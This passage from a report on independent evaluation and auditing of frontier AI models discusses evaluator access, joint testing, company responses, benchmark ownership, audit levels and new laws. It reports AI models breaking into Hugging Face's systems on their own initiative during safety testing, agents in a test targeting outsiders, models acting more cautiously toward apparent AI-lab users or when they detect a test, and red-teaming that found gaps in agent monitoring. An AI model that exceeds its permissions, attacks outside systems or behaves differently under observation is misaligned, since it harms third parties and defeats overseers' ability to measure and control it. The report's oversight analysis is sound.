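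OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check for confidential information and would not judge the conclusions about risk, and it reports that it did not change its conclusions or tone. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI describes its reviews more broadly, as covering factual accuracy as well as confidentiality.

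If developers can block evaluators' reports, the published reports can be misleading as a group even if each one is accurate. Suppose evaluators write 20 reports, five of them unfavourable, and developers block four of those five. Readers then see one unfavourable report out of 16, or 6%, when the true share is 25%.

Secrecy also limits checking inside the evaluator's organisation. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces the risk of a leak but leaves fewer colleagues who can look for mistakes.

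### What outside work adds to accuracy

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes three functions of outside assessment. Confirmation checks the developer's own work, robustness testing examines the same claims with different methods, and supplementation adds expertise or staff the developer lacks.

The most direct way to confirm a result is to repeat the test. The forum says assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Repeating a test can uncover mistakes in how the developer ran it, or show that a small change in wording affects the score. Assessors need nearly the same version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, which are often hard to get.

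Reviewers can also examine a test's design without running it, for example by asking whether a hacking exercise measures offensive skill or only puzzle-solving. But they will miss any error that appears only when the test runs.

In 2025, OpenAI chose a design review for its open model gpt-oss. It had trained the model further in dangerous skills to estimate the worst an attacker could do with it, and few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that experiment. Over several weeks, OpenAI shared its methods and results with outside reviewers and changed the final training procedure on their advice. It also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

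In a third form of confirmation, which the forum calls holistic review, a reviewer follows the developer's reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion. METR (2026) did this for part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey about use of the model. METR found that the survey had too few participants, that its questions were not detailed enough, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

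METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. It was persuaded by evidence that appeared later, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The review therefore showed that Anthropic's argument was inadequate. That could matter more for a later model, if the same weak survey were used to support a conclusion that was no longer true.

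Reviews like this can also change what developers publish. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of that report. For an earlier report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and a revision it received on 3 March. It expected the public version to follow the revision. These are only two cases, but they are more direct evidence of an effect on published claims than a repeated test that confirms a score.

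Robustness testing can find problems that the developer's own methods miss. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Employees of METR and Redwood Research worked together on a similar exercise at OpenAI, announced in October. Both exercises found previously unknown vulnerabilities in the companies' monitoring that repeating the companies' existing tests might not have revealed. However, disagreement is harder to interpret when the outsider uses a different method, because the outsider and the developer may have measured different things.

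In one example of supplementation, OpenAI asked a panel of biology experts to try their own scenarios on versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that did not refuse harmful requests. The experts rated how much the models would help someone like themselves and how much they would help a novice. They could recognise useful laboratory advice better than a general evaluator, but they did not watch novices try to use it. In the randomised biology trial by Hong and colleagues, specialists and forecasters greatly overestimated how often novices would succeed. Expert ratings are therefore good evidence of the quality of a model's advice, but weaker evidence of what a novice would achieve with it.

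### Joint tests as comparisons between laboratories

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has published three joint testing exercises. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members changed its mandate and name after a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

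| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One foundation model (a general-purpose AI model), as a proof of concept | Led by the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore |
| February 2025 | How well models follow safety rules in different languages; a separate part covered cybersecurity | Language part led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea |
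| July 2025 | AI agents, including their cybersecurity skills | The same nine members |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot as a first attempt to clarify how countries should test models together. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) similarly describes the language exercise as a way to build a better shared method. AISI also presents all three exercises as a way to refine testing practice. The exercises are therefore better evidence about how to run joint tests than about whether any particular model is safe.

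Joint testing exercises, as comparisons between laboratories, contain fewer independent measurements than their lists of participants suggest. Nine members took part in the July 2025 exercise, but only three ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines this problem by coding each institute's role in each exercise, which gives 29 records. It separates the authority to design a test from the ability to run the models, because an institute can contribute to an exercise without designing tests or running models.

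Three laboratories are too few to measure precisely how much laboratories' scores differ. Suppose three laboratories test the same model and their scores have a standard deviation of 4 points. If such scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation between laboratories runs from about 2 to 25 points. With nine laboratories and the same observed spread, it would run from about 3 to 8 points.

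Testing in several languages makes the comparison harder still. If one institute tests a model in French and rates 90% of its answers safe, while another tests it in Japanese and rates 80% safe, the model may be less safe in Japanese, or the second institute may grade more strictly. To help tell which, both could also run the test in English. If the first then rated 92% of answers safe and the second 86%, the difference in their set-ups would explain about six of the ten points, provided it had the same effect in every language.

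The network's later guidance for third-party evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, states that scoring criteria and graders should always be the same. Prompts and model settings should also be the same if the aim is to see how models respond to identical conditions, but they can differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. Two institutes that get different scores with different prompts may therefore both have followed the guidance.

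If a shared judge model misunderstands Kiswahili, every institute that uses it will make the same errors when scoring Kiswahili answers. The guidance therefore tells evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

The exercises are also becoming dated. In November 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* reported finding no joint exercise published after July 2025. The United States did not take part in the latest exercise, so the results do not compare the American institute with the others on tests of agents.

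### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

An accurate finding reduces risk only if someone acts on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence that companies had responded to outside evaluations. It covers reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026.

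| Stage of the study | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about leading models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that may indicate a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of these 179, findings with a qualifying company response | 25 |

An adverse finding had to rest on empirical evidence and concern an identifiable model or developer. Casper and colleagues used the developers' own safety policies to judge whether it might be a hazard. A response could be, for example, a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. To count, it had to be specific and proportionate to the risk, and the company had to document it publicly and attribute it to the finding. By this definition, 154 of the 179 findings (86%) had no response.

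Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The 86% figure is the share of findings that got no public response crediting the outsider who found the problem, so it doesn't show that companies ignored those findings. A company might fix a problem without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting anyone outside the company. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. Public evidence shows only that the rate is at least 14%.

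The choice of reports may also affect the result in either direction. If a developer fixes a fault before release, the evaluator may never publish the finding, so the sample loses a success. A developer may use its contract to keep an unfavourable finding private, which removes a possible failure. Companies also had at most a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026 before the study appeared in November.

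A company might credit an outsider for a change it had already planned, so even explicit credit is imperfect evidence of influence. OpenAI's record of the gpt-oss review is more informative because it lists individual recommendations and the company's decision on each. If developers routinely published such records, researchers could check whether each change solved the problem.

The study supports the claim that developers rarely give the public a way to verify that they have acted on outside findings. It doesn't measure whether outside evaluations are accurate or whether they make developers' claims more accurate. Anthropic's revised risk reports are relevant to the second question, but a revised argument isn't the kind of mitigation Casper and colleagues counted.

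### Too little time and too little access

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that testers said developers were giving them far less time before releases, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers often had to share one connection with a limit on requests, which they soon reached, so they could not run large evaluations before the model came out.

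These limits matter most for long tasks. On AISI's Zero Energy range, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. A tester with three days and a connection that allowed one run at a time could complete only one such run, and 12 consecutive runs would take about three weeks. AISI's 12 runs of the faster GPT-6.2 Astra took at least 120 hours in total, but AISI tested the model between 10 and 13 November. It must have done some of the runs at the same time, which a strict limit on requests could have prevented.

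A model's failure in a short test is especially weak evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability, so an evaluator who had three days should report that time limit beside any finding that the ability is absent.

Cost also limits testing. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder hacking benchmark that would use serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. Such a benchmark would largely avoid leaked answers, but information about one vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000. At those prices, 20 vulnerabilities would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running the tests.

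Evaluators also depend on developers' goodwill, because companies give access to unreleased models voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports, 12 of them produced in partnership with the developer. The other three cover publicly downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, so it depends on developers mainly for access. It could test a company's public model without permission, but it would not normally get the model's raw reasoning or a version without safeguards.

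There may also be too few people with the right skills. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* cites Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. He also says auditors need to talk to the company's staff, because a million documents can be as useless as none.

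### When a test reaches real systems

Testing can itself cause harm. During safety testing in July 2026, OpenAI's models, acting on their own initiative, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the same month, agents in an AISI test targeted outsiders, so the problem extends beyond developers' own tests. Evaluators need to give a model realistic tools to find out what it can do, but those tools can cause real damage if the test environment doesn't contain them.

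Such a failure can also spoil the measurement. A model that leaves its test environment is no longer doing the task the score is meant to describe, and it may find answers or resources the evaluator did not intend to provide. However, the incident gives more direct evidence than an artificial test can of how a model behaves around real systems.

Outside researchers studied the Hugging Face incident. On 28 July, METR published a proposal for investigating cases in which agents act against people's intentions. It covered the questions to answer, the access investigators might need and how to share the findings. METR later published an investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. On 30 September, its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident and similar risks across the industry. An investigation like this starts from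 a real incident, so it doesn't have to assume that behaviour in a test resembles behaviour elsewhere. But it comes too late to prevent that incident, and investigators still need the developer's records.

Attackers can target evaluators too. METR disclosed on 31 August that earlier in the year attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, and that attackers had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. It believes they obtained no sensitive information. Developers have a legitimate reason to demand good security before they share an unreleased model, though they could also use security as an excuse to withhold access.

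The incidents strengthened the case for outside testing before a model is finished. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, argued that a capable, misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests, so checks just before release would come too late. NPR reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding their work with outside evaluators after the incidents. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, where they would have access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings.

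Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information from a report, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that decisions about redactions would be political and commercial. She also called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that evaluators who work beside a company's staff may come to share their outlook. Working inside the company would give evaluators more time and information, but might make them less willing to criticise it.

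A model's behaviour could also depend on who the user appears to be. In August, researchers at Transluce varied the user's apparent identity while keeping the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. An evaluator whose sessions look like those of the company's staff might therefore see slightly safer behaviour than the public sees.

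## Who owns, funds and regulates the tests

AI developers often decide in advance which tests of their models to pay for, who will see the questions and whether to publish the results. These decisions can give a misleading picture even if the evaluator runs every test correctly.

### How money and access bias correct results

Funding affects what evaluators measure. Suppose one model scores 80% on mathematics benchmarks and 60% on biology benchmarks, and a rival scores the reverse. If sponsors paid for three mathematics benchmarks and one biology benchmark, the first model averages 75% and the second 65%. All eight scores are accurate, but the first model leads by ten points only because sponsors funded more mathematics benchmarks.

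Developers can also choose who checks their work. If each auditor independently has a 20% chance of approving a flawed safety argument, a developer that privately approaches three has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting at least one favourable report, and it can publish only that one. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for standard terms of engagement to stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor.

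An evaluator can have a conflict of interest without taking fees. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies, according to NPR. It also works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. None of this shows that METR softened a result. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Disclosing them helps readers judge the work but doesn't remove the bias.

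Limited access to a model can narrow what an independent evaluator tests. OpenAI agreed to give the nonprofit SecureBio five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra's biology skills before release. SecureBio got four, and it reduced the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio's results may all be correct, but they cover fewer questions than it would have chosen to ask.

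### OpenAI's stake in FrontierMath

When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it did not say that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI required OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and OpenAI gave permission only ahead of the o3 announcement that December. Epoch AI then made the partnership public, but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know the details either, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

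A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement. In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- It can see all the questions, and all the solutions except those to a held-out set of 50.
- Epoch AI may test any model on the problems and publish the results.
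- Epoch AI may not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

OpenAI had therefore announced o3's score of over 25% on a test that it owned and could read. Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and an OpenAI researcher denied that the company had used them to guide o3's development. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's report was accurate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. But he said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out set, which it was still preparing.

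A held-out set of 50 problems can reveal only a large leak. If a model solves about 25% of the problems, the standard error of the difference between its scores on the 50 held-out problems and the other 250 is

√( 0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/250) ) = 0.067

Even if the two groups are equally hard, access to the solutions would have to raise the score by about 13 points to produce a significant gap. OpenAI also has the held-out questions, so the set would not protect against a developer that hired mathematicians to solve them or trained its model on similar problems.

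There is no public evidence that OpenAI misused its access. Epoch AI's own score for o3 was lower, but it came from a different version of the model, so it doesn't establish whether misuse occurred. For several weeks, though, readers judged OpenAI's record score without being told that the company owned the problems and had access to the solutions.

OpenAI's funding also helped pay for FrontierMath, since a benchmark of this quality is expensive to write. Epoch AI had approached several potential funders. It has promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish the same information. Our World in Data, which republishes FrontierMath scores, now states OpenAI's role alongside the scores.

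### Who can correct or retire a benchmark

A benchmark's steward maintains it and decides when to correct items, issue a new version or withdraw the test. If someone else owns the benchmark, that can limit what the steward may do. Under the January 2025 terms, for example, Epoch AI would need OpenAI's permission to give the FrontierMath problems to an outside auditor, even one who only wanted to look for wrong answers.

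The steward of a public benchmark may have too little control over its use. OpenAI could recommend that developers stop reporting SWE-bench Verified, but it couldn't require them to. Developers also ran different versions of the test under the same name. OpenAI reported results on 477 of the 500 tasks, while Anthropic used 489 for one model and all 500 for later ones. Anthropic also changed the tools and the number of runs between releases.

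Leaving out even a small share of tasks can matter when comparing models. A model that solves 70% of 477 tasks has solved 334. On the full set of 500, it would score 66.8% if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 71.4% if it solved them all. That 4.6-point range is wider than many of the leads developers announce.

When a steward corrects a benchmark, the old scores remain in press releases, papers and policy documents. Whether anyone can update them depends on the type of correction and what the evaluator kept. If the steward removed faulty items, item-level results are enough to recalculate the score. If it corrected an answer key, software can rescore the model's saved answers. But if it rewrote a question, the model has to answer again, which is impossible once the developer has withdrawn it. A claim should therefore name the benchmark's version, so that readers can at least tell whether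 a later correction affects it.

### How much confidence an audit can give

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors examine whole companies as well as their models, and that they report an AI Assurance Level for each audit. The level shows how much the auditor verified and how much it took on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
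| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks; several versions of a model, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months; some access to model internals, samples of test logs, staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs |
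| 3, high | Several years; full access to every model, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

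In January 2026, the paper described level 1 as achievable and recommended it as a baseline for all leading developers, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Levels 3 and 4 might become feasible in 2027 with enough investment, according to the paper. Its cost estimates, described as very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4.

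By this standard, SecureBio's four days fell well short of level 1. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had roughly the access that level 1 requires.

The levels do not come with error rates, but a reader can calculate one for part of an audit. At level 2, an auditor reruns a sample of the developer's internal tests. If the developer ran 40 tests and misreported four, an auditor who picked ten at random would miss all four 30% of the time, even if every rerun were perfect.

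Higher levels mainly give more protection against concealment, but they can't supply a valid test where none exists. An auditor with full access could confirm that a developer ran a bias benchmark honestly, and the score might still reflect the model's reasoning ability more than its bias. The paper tells auditors to check validity, but checking validity depends on the state of the science as well as on access.

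### Where the car and accounting analogies fail

Euro NCAP has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Manufacturers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. They complained at first that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Some researchers want a similar system for AI, in which outsiders run every headline benchmark using the same method and publish the results at launch.

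The comparison with Euro NCAP works well for testing methods. Euro NCAP has repeatedly made its tests stricter, and it marks ratings from different eras as incomparable, which AI developers rarely do with scores from different versions of a benchmark. The comparison works less well for safety, because a star rating for AI would imply more than the tests can support. A car on the road is nearly the same as the one that was crash-tested, while a developer can change a model or its safeguards within days of a test. Unlike a car, a model can also memorise a test or behave differently when it detects one. And people who want to misuse a model will look for the weaknesses that testers missed.

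Financial auditing is a closer model for checking a company's claims about itself. The United States developed common accounting rules after the Great Depression exposed misleading company accounts. In 2002, after more scandals, it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a comparable body that could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation.

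Accountants can compare a reported balance with a bank's records. An AI auditor can similarly use records to check claims such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised, reported all the results and released the version it tested. But no company file contains the true probability that a model will help someone build a weapon, so auditors could read the same files and reasonably reach different conclusions about that risk.

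Accounting hasn't solved the conflict of interest that arises when companies hire and pay their own auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* would allow a similar arrangement at its lower levels, with safeguards such as waiting periods before staff move between auditor and developer. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

### What the rules require

Few current rules and commitments deal directly with the accuracy of test results. Most cover documents, the conduct of auditors or access.

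| Rule or commitment | Accuracy of results | Access for outsiders | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Indirectly, through state-of-the-art test methods | Outside evaluators not required | Required |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Indirectly, through standards for tests | Outside evaluators expected, with exceptions | Yes |
| California SB 813 | No | No duty to hire a verifier | Annual reports from verifiers |
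| California AB 1405 | No | No | Registration and signed audit reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Indirectly, through a compliance audit | Annual audit from 2028 | Required |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No | Pledge to use an outside auditor or evaluator | Not the main subject |
| Embedded evaluators (voluntary) | No | Access similar to an employee's | Depends on the agreement |

**European Union.** Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, and to document adversarial testing. Developers may do this themselves. They can also sign the code of practice to help show compliance. Signatories agree to use qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable.

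California's SB 813 and AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency must set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one, according to the text on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A verifier may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

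From January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or carries out the audits it covers to join a public register. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it, according to the official summary on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier version would have barred them from accepting a job there for 12 months after the audit, which is closer to the waiting period that *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends.

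An older state law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, comes closer to requiring accuracy. It bars developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest claim based on a faulty benchmark would probably be legal.

Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the duty applies to frontier model developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each developer must have a framework, which the Illinois General Assembly defines as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks.

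From January 2028, an independent auditor will check each year whether the developer complies with the law's section on frameworks, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Another firm, Cooley (2026), sees this as a shift from requiring companies to describe their safety processes to requiring them to show that the processes work. The auditor can find out whether a developer ran the tests it promised in its framework, but a company could comply fully while relying on a benchmark that measures the danger poorly. The state can impose penalties of up to $3 million per violation, according to the Daily Herald.

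On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, promising to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. NPR reported that the accord was a sign that the government would not regulate for now. In July, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives had introduced a stricter bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill would require annual audits of large developers, and roughly the five biggest would also have to retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment.

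**Embedded evaluators.** Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that leading developers committed in September to giving outsiders employee-like access to training, testing and deployment. Apollo warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the arrangement succeeding. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recommends that such evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

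Anthropic's first partner for this work was the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. Days later, more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking that evaluators keep full editorial control and have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture's business with Anthropic appears to conflict with the second condition. According to NPR, the two companies did not address the potential conflict in their press releases.

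### Whether the law should require independent testing

The best argument for a legal duty is that developers can now set the terms of outside testing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that changing this would take legal mandates. A duty would also bind a developer that wanted no outside testing.

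Cost is a weak objection for the largest companies. A $1 million audit at level 2 would cost 0.2% of the revenue at which the Illinois duty begins. The shortage of evaluators is more serious. Andrew Freedman, who leads the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work. If a law created demand faster than people could learn the work, companies might get superficial audits that reassure the public without finding much. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected to both the cost and the immaturity of the field in a letter about AB 1405, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

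Developers also have secrets to protect, and every outsider with access to an unreleased model is another possible source of a leak. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and security testers under strict terms. That argument is reasonable for documents, but less so for the weights of a dangerous model, which a thief could copy and use.

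Opponents have a stronger argument when they say that testing methods are immature. Developers and evaluators told NPR that evaluation science cannot yet ensure that AI systems behave as people intend. If passing a test gives a company legal protection, errors in the test become more harmful. California's legislators weakened this protection in stages. An early version of SB 813 would have let developers defend themselves in court by showing that their model was certified. A later version created a presumption that they had taken reasonable care, which the other side could rebut. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

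Laws can also lock in a standard too early. If a 2025 statute had required a minimum score on SWE-bench Verified, it would have been out of date within a year, when OpenAI's audit found that many of the benchmark's tests rejected correct solutions. SB 813 reduces this risk by requiring the agency to review its criteria regularly.

These objections apply mainly to laws that require a particular score. A law could instead let evaluators choose the tests and guarantee them 20 business days for testing, access to a version of the model without safeguards, and the right to publish unfavourable findings. It would also have to specify who chooses and pays the evaluator, because a developer that must undergo an audit can still look for a lenient auditor.
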